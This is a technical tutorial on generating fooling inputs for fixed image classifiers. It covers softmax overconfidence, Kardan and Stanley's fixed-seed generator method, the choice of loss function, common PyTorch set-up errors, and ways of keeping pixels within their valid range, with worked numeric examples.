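# Training a generator network to find inputs that fool a fixed classifier

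## Fooling inputs and the ways to search for them

A fooling input is one that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, even though the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes or people cannot recognise it. The usual examples are images, such as white noise that an image classifier labels a lion with near certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the name "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), and researchers have since found several ways of producing them. One way is to feed the output of a small network, the generator, into a fixed classifier and train the generator until the classifier gives its output the wanted label.

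### Classifiers, confidence and gradients

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one raw score for each class on a fixed list. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence in a class is the probability it gives to that class. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. An image can therefore have a low score for every class and still get a confident label, as long as one score is much higher than the rest. With ten classes, a score 7 higher than nine equal scores gives a confidence of 99.2%. The probabilities also sum to 1 over the listed classes, so the classifier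 can't answer "none of these" unless the list includes it as a class.

A classifier's confidence can exceed its accuracy even on familiar kinds of input. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier gave its top class an average probability of 0.981 over 1,000 images and classified 92.4% of them correctly.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes), and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input pixels, which shows how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the loss. A search for a misleading image can use this gradient to choose how to change each pixel. In *Explaining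 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only the gradient's sign. They shifted every pixel of the MNIST test images (small pictures of handwritten digits) by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the loss. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A frozen network's weights stay fixed while gradients still pass through it. Freezing the classifier matters in a search for fooling inputs because, if its weights changed, the result would apply to a different classifier from the one being tested.

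### Fooling inputs and adversarial examples

The images that Goodfellow and colleagues altered are adversarial examples, which are real inputs changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. For example, the classifier might label a photograph a library when it still looks like a lion. An adversarial example has a correct label, whereas white noise belongs to none of the available classes. Goodfellow and colleagues use the older term "rubbish class" for inputs like white noise and say the classifier should assign nearly equal probability to every class when given one.

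Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, define an adversarial example as a misclassified input from the distribution of inputs that belong to a known class, and a fooling input as one from outside that distribution that the classifier still confidently puts into a known class. An adversarial attack therefore has to stay close to its starting image, whereas a search for fooling inputs has no original to stay close to and needs only an image that nobody would recognise and that the classifier labels with high confidence.

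In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) consider fooling a more severe failure than adversarial error in some respects, because a fooling image need never contain any trace of the class. The distinction between fooling and adversarial images is not sharp, though. *AdvFoolGen* (2020) describes a generator that visibly distorts real images, pushing them towards the boundary between the two classes with the lowest predicted probabilities. The results fall somewhere between the two kinds of image, and the paper describes human labelling of them as infeasible.

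### Why confidence stays high far from the training data

Kardan and Stanley illustrate the problem with a classifier that separates apples from watermelons by weight. Its training set holds two apples (0.2 and 0.25 kg) and two watermelons (5.25 and 7.3 kg). A standard method puts the border halfway between the heaviest apple and the lightest watermelon, at 2.75 kg. The classifier therefore labels a 50 kg object a watermelon, even though the object is far heavier than any fruit in the training set.

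The confidence makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of "watermelon" at weight $w$ follows the logistic curve

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(w - 2.75)}}$$

A fruit of 2.5 kg is then an apple with probability 62%, and one of 1.5 kg with probability 92%, which is sensible near the border. The lightest training watermelon gets a 99.3% probability of being a watermelon. The 50 kg object gets a probability within $10^{-40}$ of 1, higher than that of any training watermelon. Confidence here depends on the distance to the border and hardly at all on resemblance to the training data.

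Kardan and Stanley call this overgeneralisation. Training rewards a classifier for separating the classes, but the loss doesn't penalise it for assigning the empty space beyond them to a class, because no training example lies there. Kardan and Stanley showed the effect in two dimensions by training conventional networks on points from two concentric circles, one circle per class. The output for the inner class stayed high throughout the empty middle of its circle, and the output for the outer class stayed high as far out as they plotted. A network with three hidden layers found a better border than a network with one, but it also gave high outputs in regions far from any training point.

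Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2015 that in a space with many dimensions, the region a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the part its training examples occupy, so a synthetic image can be deep inside the "lion" region without being near any image of a lion. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if it has whatever feature distinguishes the two animals.

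Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to linearity. Most networks consist largely of parts that behave like linear functions, and the output of a linear function keeps growing as the input moves away from the data. To test this idea, they fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted any probability above 0.5 as an error. A maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its errors. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, erred on 59.8%. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points in the input space, made no errors. But such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions that resisted adversarial changes ended in high training error.

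About two thirds of the values in a Gaussian sample of this kind lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the noise in this experiment did not consist of valid MNIST images, and part of the effect may come from the magnitude of the values. Gupta and colleagues found that networks also assign high confidence to nearly black images whose values all lie within the valid range. Their program starts from a black image, gives one randomly chosen colour channel of one pixel a new value between 0 and 1, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. Across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it reached a median confidence of 98.02% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, after altering 1.25% of the pixels. ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, was easier to fool, with a median confidence of 99.61%.

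*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a widely adopted strategy for reducing a classifier's overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, which is to add a set of outliers to the training data and penalise confidence on them. Choosing the outliers is difficult because unfamiliar inputs are far more numerous and varied than any sample of them. When Li and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), it became better at flagging most kinds of unfamiliar image but no better at flagging MNIST digits, and it lost over 10% in accuracy on altered images of the classes it knew.

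Nguyen and colleagues hoped that models that also estimate how probable the input is would do better, because a low estimate could be used to discount a confident label. They could not test this at ImageNet scale in 2015. Later evidence is discouraging, as Li and colleagues found that models that fitted the familiar data better were often no better at detecting unfamiliar images, and sometimes worse.

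### Four things a search can vary

Here $f$ is the frozen classifier, $t$ is the target class, and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as $f$'s confidence in $t$ rises. Search methods differ in what they change to lower $\ell$.

**The pixels.** The search edits the image $x$ directly:

$$\min_x \; \ell(f(x), t) \quad \text{with every pixel between 0 and 1}$$

A search over pixel values can follow the gradient, or it can try random changes without using gradients and keep those that help, as Gupta and colleagues' program does. Each pixel value is a separate unknown, so an MNIST image has 784 unknowns and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

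**The code fed to a pretrained generator.** Here a generator $G$ has already learned, from real photographs, to turn a short list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, froze both the generator and the classifier and adjusted only the code $y$, maximising

$$\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

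where $\Phi_h$ is the activation of a chosen neuron $h$ and the second term discourages extreme codes. Their aim was close to the opposite of fooling. They wanted recognisable pictures that would reveal what a neuron had learned to detect, and they knew that unrestricted pixel search tends to produce fooling images instead. A pretrained generator confines the search to pictures it is able to draw, which makes it a good tool for visualisation and a poor one for reaching the empty regions where fooling inputs lie.

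**The weights of a generator with a fixed seed.** The generator $g_\theta$ starts out untrained. Its input, the seed $z$, is an array of random numbers that never changes, and gradient descent adjusts the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell(f(g_\theta(z)), t)$$

Kardan and Stanley's method needs no photographs. It trains a generator network, whose weights indirectly describe a single image, until that image fools the classifier. Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2015 were made in a similar way. They came from small networks that map pixel coordinates to colours, and evolution altered the networks' weights and wiring. Kardan and Stanley class that work as direct search for images, but judged by what the search changes, it is closer to their own method, with evolution in place of gradients.

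A search can optimize the weights of a generator that must work for many seeds or images. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that convert any image into an adversarial example against a target classifier. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), writes the objective as a sum over a set of source images, with one term that keeps each output close to its source and another that changes the classifier's answer. Training minimizes this sum over the generator's weights, so one set of weights has to work for every image in the set. Training takes more computation than a single search, but each new adversarial example then takes only one pass through the generator. Without the closeness term, and with random seeds in place of photographs, the same method would produce fooling inputs.

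### The origin of the fixed-seed generator

Navid Kardan and Kenneth Stanley, of the University of Central Florida, described the fixed-seed method in 2016 under the name "fooling generator network". A conference version of their paper followed as *Mitigating Fooling With Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer Neural Networks* (2017). They had designed a new output layer, COOL, which gives each class several competing output units, and they wanted a simple way to measure how easily a network with this layer could be fooled compared with a conventional one. They claimed two main advantages over earlier searches. First, the method needs no constrained optimisation, because a suitable activation function at the generator's output, such as a sigmoid, keeps every pixel within range. Second, the choice of architecture can indirectly impose desirable properties on the images. A convolutional generator,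 for instance, would give its output some of the properties of natural images. They also noted that standard machine learning packages already supplied almost all the parts.

### What a tester learns from a fooling input

The top softmax probability is one of the most common scores for deciding whether an input resembles the training data, and a system may act on confident answers and send the others to a person. Fooling inputs show that this practice can fail, because the classifier labels them confidently even though they don't resemble the training data. The difficulty of finding one also gives a rough indication of how much of the input space the classifier labels with confidence, which is how Kardan and Stanley meant to use it.

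They acknowledge that a deployed system may rarely meet images that resemble nothing in the world and were optimised to trigger a mistake, and that a successful search proves such inputs exist without showing how often they occur. But the underlying weakness also appears without a search. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on ordinary photographs from outside the training classes. When thresholds on scores computed from the classifier's outputs were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

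Kardan and Stanley found another problem when they trained five conventional convolutional networks on two MNIST digits each and merged their outputs into one ten-digit classifier. A network trained only on 0s and 1s still produces an answer for a 7, and if its confidence is high enough, that answer can override the one from the network trained on 7s. The merged classifier identified 79.4% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.14% for a conventional network trained on all ten digits together.

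## Setting up and training the generator

Kardan and Stanley's method trains the generator on a single example. The input is a seed, and the label is the class the tester wants the classifier to output. The tester needs complete access to the classifier because the gradients must pass through its weights to reach the generator.

### The training loop

The tester first chooses a target class $t$ and draws the seed $z$. Kardan and Stanley used a seed the size of an MNIST image with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but the seed can have any size that the generator accepts. The generator $g$, with weights $\theta$, turns the seed into an image, and the frozen classifier $f$ turns the image into a probability for each class. With cross-entropy as the loss, the search solves

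$$\min_\theta \; -\ln p_t \quad \text{where } p = f(g_\theta(z))$$

The loss is 0 when the classifier is certain of the target class, and it grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches 0.

To update the weights, the program runs both networks forward, computes the loss and backpropagates it through the classifier and then the generator. If $x$ is the generated image and $\ell$ the loss, the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

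$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} \, \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the pixel gradient that a direct search over pixels would also use. The second comes from the generator and shows how each of its weights affects each pixel. Gradient descent then changes $\theta$ and nothing else. In pseudocode:

```
freeze the weights of f and put f in evaluation mode
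choose target class t, threshold c, budget N, learning rate r
draw the seed z once
give the generator g its starting weights θ

for n = 0, 1, ..., N:
    x = g(z; θ)                      # the generated image
    p = f(x)                         # probabilities from the frozen classifier
    if p[t] > c: return x and n      # success after n updates
    if n == N: return "failed"
    loss = -log(p[t])
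    d = gradient of loss with respect to θ, computed through f and g
    θ = θ - r * d
```

The loop checks the classifier's confidence before the first update, so a run whose untrained generator already reaches the target is recorded as succeeding after zero updates. A run succeeds if it reaches the target confidence within the update budget. Kardan and Stanley set the target at 99% and the budget at 10,000 updates, so a run that ended at 98% would have counted as a failure. A failed run doesn't prove that the classifier has no fooling input for that class, since a different seed or different starting weights might have led to one.

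The seed has to be drawn once, before the training loop starts. Drawing a new one at each update would change the task, because the same weights would have to work for every seed, and the generator might learn to produce the same image for all of them.

Nothing in the loss measures whether the image resembles the target class. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) treats this gap as a defect in data-free image synthesis, which tries to recover images like the training data from a trained classifier alone. It reports that existing methods produce images far from the training data because the space of possible images is so large. It corrects this by guiding the search with a text-to-image diffusion model, which has learned what pictures look like, and by matching the statistics of the generated images to statistics stored inside the classifier. A fooling search uses neither correction.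 The loss still allows a recognisable image, so somebody has to look at the result before calling it a fooling input.

### Why cross-entropy works better than distance

Kardan and Stanley first write the objective as a distance,

$$\min_\theta \; \lVert f(g_\theta(z)) - e_t \rVert_2$$

where $e_t$ is the one-hot target, a vector with 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. They then note that cross-entropy can replace the distance, and they use cross-entropy in their experiments without giving a reason. A case with two classes supplies one.

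Let $s$ be the target's score minus the other class's score. The target probability is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and it changes with the score at the rate $p(1-p)$. The classifier's output is $(p, 1-p)$ and the target is $(1, 0)$, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. The two losses have these gradients with respect to the score:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\sqrt{2}\,(1-p) = -\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p) \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{ds}(-\ln p) = -(1-p)$$

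| Target probability | Size of gradient, distance | Size of gradient, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00014 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.01 |

The distance gives almost no gradient when the target probability is near 0, where the search would benefit most from one. At a probability of 0.0001, the cross-entropy gradient is about 7,000 times larger, because the logarithm's derivative, $1/p$, cancels the factor $p$ in the gradient. Squaring the distance doesn't help, since the gradient at 0.0001 is still only about 0.0004.

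Searches often start this far from the target. Kardan and Stanley's conventional MNIST classifier confidently labelled plain uniform noise as an 8 more than 60% of the time, leaving very little probability for the other nine digits. With more than two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is $p_t - 1$ for the target's score and $p_k$ for the score of every other class $k$. If the target is 3 and the classifier initially gives 3 a probability of 0.0001 and 8 a probability of 0.999, an update pushes the score for 3 up and the score for 8 down almost equally, and barely pushes the other eight scores.

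A weak gradient slows a search but doesn't necessarily stop it. Nguyen and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the pixels using the softmax probability itself, whose gradient has the same factor $p(1-p)$, and still produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Optimisers such as Adam compensate for much of the weakness because they divide each step by the recent size of the gradient. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, however, the choice of loss can determine whether a run finishes within its compute budget.

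A third option is a margin loss. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, describes the one that Carlini and Wagner use to turn real images into adversarial examples of a chosen class. It works on the raw scores $s_k$:

$$\max\Big(\max_{k \neq t} s_k - s_t, \; -\kappa\Big)$$

The margin loss's gradient keeps the same strength until the target's score leads the highest rival's by $\kappa$, then drops to zero. Kim's example code sets $\kappa$ to 0, which is enough to change a label but not to produce high confidence. In the worst case, where all the rivals tie, 99% confidence requires a lead of about 6.8 with ten classes and 11.5 with a thousand. Cross-entropy needs no such setting, since its gradient shrinks to zero only as the confidence approaches 100%.

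Computing either loss correctly requires knowing whether the classifier returns raw scores or probabilities. Library functions for cross-entropy usually expect raw scores and apply softmax themselves. If the classifier has already applied softmax, the second softmax can't give any of ten classes more than 23.2%, because its inputs are all between 0 and 1. The loss then never falls below 1.46, however good the image is.

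Kardan and Stanley's COOL layer raises a related question. It multiplies the values of a class's $\omega$ output units to get the class's final score. Kardan and Stanley trained the generator on the errors of the individual units and not on the product. If the loss is the cross-entropy that COOL networks use in training, which gives each unit of the target class a target of $1/\omega$, it equals

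$$\frac{-\ln P}{\omega} + \ln \omega$$

where $P$ is the product after scaling to a maximum of 1. The two losses therefore have the same minimum, but for the same learning rate the loss on the units gives steps $\omega$ times smaller than the loss on $-\ln P$. The stopping test should still use $P$, because that is the confidence the finished classifier reports.

### One update in numbers

A generator with two output pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Its seed is $(1, 0.5)$, and each pixel has two weights and a bias, all starting at zero. The generator computes a raw output $a_i$ for each pixel and passes it through a sigmoid to get the pixel value $y_i$:

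$$a_i = w_{i1} \cdot 1 + w_{i2} \cdot 0.5 + b_i \qquad\qquad y_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i}}$$

The frozen classifier computes the score $s = 4y_1 - 4y_2$ and gives the target class the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. This probability is high when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark.

With all weights at zero, both raw outputs are 0 and both pixels are 0.5. The score is 0, the target probability is 50% and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693.

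Backpropagation starts at the score, where the gradient is $p - 1 = -0.5$. Multiplying by the classifier's weights, 4 and −4, gives −2 for the first pixel and 2 for the second. The slope of a sigmoid at 0 is 0.25, so the gradients at the raw outputs are −0.5 and 0.5. Each weight's gradient is the gradient at the raw output times the seed value that the weight acts on. For the first pixel, the gradients are −0.5 and −0.25 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. The second pixel has the same gradients with the opposite sign.

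With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent subtracts these gradients from the starting zeros. The first pixel's weights become 0.5 and 0.25 and its bias 0.5. Its new raw output is

$$0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.125$$

and the second pixel's is −1.125. Running both networks forward again gives the values in the last column:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 0, 0 | 1.125, −1.125 |
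| Pixels | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.755, 0.245 |
| Score | 0 | 2.04 |
| Target probability | 50% | 88.5% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.122 |

A second update adds much less, bringing the probability to 91.0%, because the gradient at the score has shrunk from −0.5 to −0.115 and the sigmoids are flatter away from 0. The score of a valid image can't exceed 4, so this classifier can't give the target a probability above 98.2%. A run with a threshold of 99% would therefore use up its whole budget and fail.

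The seed also affects the size of the step. Each raw output moved by 1.125, which is 2.25 times its gradient of 0.5. This factor is the sum of the squared seed values plus 1 for the bias ($1^2 + 0.5^2 + 1$). For 784 seed values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the factor is about 262. Kardan and Stanley's learning rate of 0.00001 therefore moved the raw outputs of their single-layer generator about as far as a rate of 0.0026 would have if applied to those outputs directly. Doubling every seed value would make these steps about four times as large, so a learning rate that works for one kind of seed may be far too high or too low for another.

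Starting every weight at zero works here because the generator has only one layer. With several layers, zero weights would block the gradient from reaching the earlier layers, so deeper generators start from small random weights.

### Set-up faults and their symptoms

Most of the mistakes in this procedure produce no error message, and some of them make the search look more successful than it is.

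Leaving the classifier's weights trainable is one of these. Suppose the update above had also changed the classifier. Its weights would have moved from 4 and −4 to 4.25 and −3.75, and the target probability would have reached 90.8% instead of 88.5%. The target probability for the original grey image, with both pixels unchanged at 0.5, would have risen from 50% to 56.2%. Over many updates, the classifier can learn to give the target label to almost anything. When this happens, its accuracy on real test images falls, and a fresh copy of the classifier gives the finished image a lower target probability.

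The PyTorch documentation page *Autograd mechanics* recommends freezing a network by calling `requires_grad_(False)` on its parameters. PyTorch still records the classifier's operations after this call, because the generated image they act on depends on the generator's trainable weights. The optimiser should also hold only the generator's weights. ESIEE's course page *Transfer Learning* warns that changing `requires_grad` doesn't remove parameters from an optimiser that already has them. If those parameters still have old gradient values, momentum or weight decay can keep changing the classifier.

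Running the frozen classifier inside a no-grad block, which switches off gradient recording for everything inside it, cuts the generator off from the loss. Such a block suits a frozen network at the start of a chain, where nothing before it needs a gradient, but here the generator comes before the classifier. With the block in place, PyTorch usually stops with an error because the loss has no gradient to compute. Detaching the generated image from the generator while the classifier is still trainable is harder to notice. The loss then has a gradient, so the program runs, but none of that gradient reaches the generator and the confidence stays exactly where it started.

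Freezing the weights isn't enough to keep the classifier fixed, because some layers behave differently in training and evaluation mode. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero, is active only in training mode. If it stays on, the same image gets a different confidence each time, and a run can meet the threshold by chance. Passing the finished image through the classifier twice reveals the problem.

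Batch normalisation causes a subtler problem if the classifier is left in training mode. Each batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from its inputs and divides them by a standard deviation. In evaluation mode it uses values stored while the classifier was learning, but in training mode it uses those of the current batch, which may be a single generated image. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* shows that every forward pass in training mode also changes the stored values, by default to 90% of the old value plus 10% of the new one. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the stored values aren't weights. After 22 passes, less than a tenth of each original value remains. A tester may notice that the confidence jumps when the classifier returns to evaluation mode, or that its accuracy on real images has dropped.

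Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, give an idea of how much these statistics can matter. They attacked an MNIST classifier by altering real digits in small gradient steps. The classifier got 7.7% of the altered digits right with its stored statistics and 69.3% with statistics from the batch. On unaltered digits the two figures were 99.2% and 99.1%, so checking ordinary accuracy wouldn't necessarily show that the classifier is in the wrong mode. These were adversarial examples, and the effect on fooling inputs could be larger, smaller or reversed.

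According to *What is the meaning of the training attribute?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, calling `eval()` on a network applies to every module inside it, switching dropout off and making batch normalisation use its stored values. But if the generator and classifier sit inside one larger model, a later call to `train()` on that model undoes an earlier `eval()` call on the classifier. ESIEE avoids this with a wrapper that returns the frozen part to evaluation mode after every call to `train()`.

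Input normalisation is another frequent source of error. Many classifiers need pixel values normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, but a generator with a sigmoid output produces values between 0 and 1. Kardan and Stanley's fooling test avoided the problem because their MNIST classifier took values between 0 and 1 directly. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers did need normalised values, but weren't used in that test. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that the right preprocessing can differ even between two versions of the same model's weights, and that the wrong preprocessing may lead to incorrect outputs.

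An earlier edition of the PyTorch documentation gives a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel of its ImageNet classifiers. Correct normalisation converts red values between 0 and 1 to values between −2.12 and 2.25. If the program skips normalisation, the classifier receives values between 0 and 1, which correspond to original red values between 0.485 and 0.714. The generator can then use less than a quarter of the range, which makes the search look harder than it is. If the program normalises twice, the classifier receives values between −11.4 and 7.7. These correspond to original red values between −2.12 and 2.25, so the search can succeed with inputs that no image file could contain.

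Kim advises keeping every image between 0 and 1 and making normalisation the first layer of the classifier, so that it happens exactly once. Two checks catch most errors of this kind. First, the classifier should reach its published accuracy on real test photographs passed through the same code. Second, the finished image, after being saved and reloaded, should get nearly the same confidence from a separate program that uses the model's official normalisation. That program should skip the official resizing and cropping, which would change an image that is already the right size.

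Finally, the untrained generator may already reach the target. On a classifier like Kardan and Stanley's, a run aimed at the digit 8 could be logged as a success after zero updates. The image still fools the classifier, but training didn't help find it. Testing the seed isn't a reliable way to detect this, because even an untrained generator changes the seed. With the usual random starting weights and a sigmoid output, a single-layer generator turns uniform noise into greyer noise with about half the spread in brightness, and the classifier may label the seed and the output differently.

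Some target classes are also much closer to noise than others. Goodfellow and colleagues took Gaussian noise and moved it one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. One step always succeeded for frogs and trucks but worked only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, with an average of 75.3% over the ten classes. Testing only frogs would make the classifier look far easier to fool than testing only aeroplanes, so it makes sense to record the starting confidence for every class and report the number of updates separately for each target.

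## Keeping the generated input within valid pixel values

A network layer can output any real number, but an image file stores only a limited range of values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Keeping every pixel in this range is called the box constraint. A search that ignores it can raise the classifier's confidence just by making the numbers larger. In the two-pixel example above, tripling both pixels after the first update would raise the target probability from 88.5% to 99.8%, above the 98.2% maximum for valid images, but the brighter pixel would then have an invalid value of 2.26.

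### Confidence without a bound

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any ReLU network has this weakness. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. In region $l$ its scores are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. The theorem assumes that no $V^l$ has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\eta > 0$ there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

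$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1 - \eta$$

and $p_k(\alpha x)$ approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

In the proof, the input $\alpha x$ moves along a straight line away from the origin as $\alpha$ grows. Each region is convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one of them. From then on, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is that class's row of the matrix. The lead of the class with the largest product $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ over every other class then grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The words "almost every" exclude the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the largest product.

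The theorem also covers networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and max or average pooling. Dividing all the scores by a constant before softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help because the lead still grows without limit.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images both outside and inside the valid range. They multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%, and repeated this 10,000 times per classifier. They then clipped the scaled images by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%. They tested both normally trained classifiers and classifiers trained with their own method, ACET. ACET adds noise images to the training data, searches near each one for the image with the highest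 confidence, and trains the classifier to be less confident there. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, normal training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Above 95% after clipping, normal training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Median factor, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
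| Above 95% after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Clipping inputs to the valid pixel range did almost nothing to protect the normally trained classifiers. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and then clipping it turns about 88% of the pixels pure white, but the classifiers still labelled these mostly white images confidently.

Restricting inputs to valid pixel values lets a fooling test distinguish between classifiers. Without this bound, every classifier in the table fails, and the two CIFAR-100 classifiers fail at the same median factor, 9.9. After clipping, however, one is overconfident on 99.8% of the images and the other on none.

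### Meeting the constraint in pixel space

The oldest approach gives the bounds to the optimiser. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for a small change $r$ that would give a real image $x$ the label $t$, and solved

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \ell(f(x + r), t) \quad \text{with every pixel of } x + r \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" used a version of L-BFGS that accepts bounds. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The paper also used an outer search to look for the smallest $c$ at which the label changed. A fooling search can drop this outer search and the term $c\,|r|$, which penalises the size of the change $r$ to the image, but it still needs an optimiser that supports bounds.

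Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared three alternatives that work with other optimisers.

**Projection** takes an ordinary gradient step and then clips every pixel to the valid range. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly with optimisers whose updates depend on earlier steps. For example, if a long run of equal gradients has pushed a pixel to its upper limit and the gradient then reverses at the same strength, momentum with a decay of 0.9 keeps pushing the pixel against the limit for six more updates.

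**Clipping inside the objective** leaves the stored values unbounded and clips them only when they are passed to the classifier, so the search minimises $\ell(f(\text{clip}(w)), t)$. The optimiser's internal state stays consistent with the stored values, but a stored value of 1.3 has the same effect as a value of 1, and its gradient is exactly zero. The gradient therefore gives no signal to darken that pixel, even if doing so would improve the image.

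**A change of variables** replaces each pixel with a smooth function of a new, unrestricted variable $w$:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a valid pixel, and any optimiser can adjust $w$ freely.

Carlini and Wagner tested each of these with seven loss functions on 1,000 random MNIST cases. For every case, they tried 20 values of the constant that balances the loss against the size of the change, running the Adam optimiser for 10,000 updates on each. They measured the distance between the original and altered digits as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so lower is better. All the attacks in this table succeeded every time.

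| Mean distance from the original | Change of variables | Clipping inside | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss, easiest target class | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Margin loss, random target class | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Margin loss, hardest target class | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |
| Cross-entropy, random target class | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |

With the margin loss, projection and the change of variables produce changes that differ in size by less than 3%. Clipping inside the objective produces changes about 20% larger for a random target. These results show no sign of the expected interference between projection and Adam's running average of past gradients.

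The change of variables succeeded less often than clipping or projection with the three poorer losses of the seven, which used the softmax probabilities directly, without a logarithm. With a random target, it succeeded in 44% to 55% of cases, compared with 63% to 71% for clipping and 71% to 74% for projection. A likely reason is that most of an MNIST image is black. Tanh is nearly flat for a black pixel, and these losses are nearly flat when the target probability is low, so the gradient contains two very small factors.

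These distances measure how well each method keeps an image close to its original, which a fooling search doesn't try to do. The success rates are more relevant to fooling, and they give no reason to prefer one method over another with either loss in the table.

### The same function at the end of a generator

The change of variables is a sigmoid in another form. Writing tanh in exponentials gives

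$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^w - e^{-w}}{e^w + e^{-w}} + 1\right) = \frac{e^w}{e^w + e^{-w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2w}} = \text{sigmoid}(2w)$$

A search over pixels and a generator can therefore meet the box constraint in exactly the same way. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid and $h_\theta(z)$ for the generator's raw outputs, the two problems are

$$\min_a \; \ell(f(\sigma(a)), t) \qquad\qquad \min_\theta \; \ell(f(\sigma(h_\theta(z))), t)$$

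Neither the pixel search nor the generator constrains the raw output $a_i$, which is a free number in the pixel search and depends on the weights in the generator. The factor of 2 in $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh a_i + 1) = \sigma(2a_i)$ affects only the step size. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the tanh form moves the sigmoid's argument four times as far per update as the sigmoid form does, because the factor doubles both the gradient with respect to $a_i$ and the effect of a change in $a_i$ on the argument.

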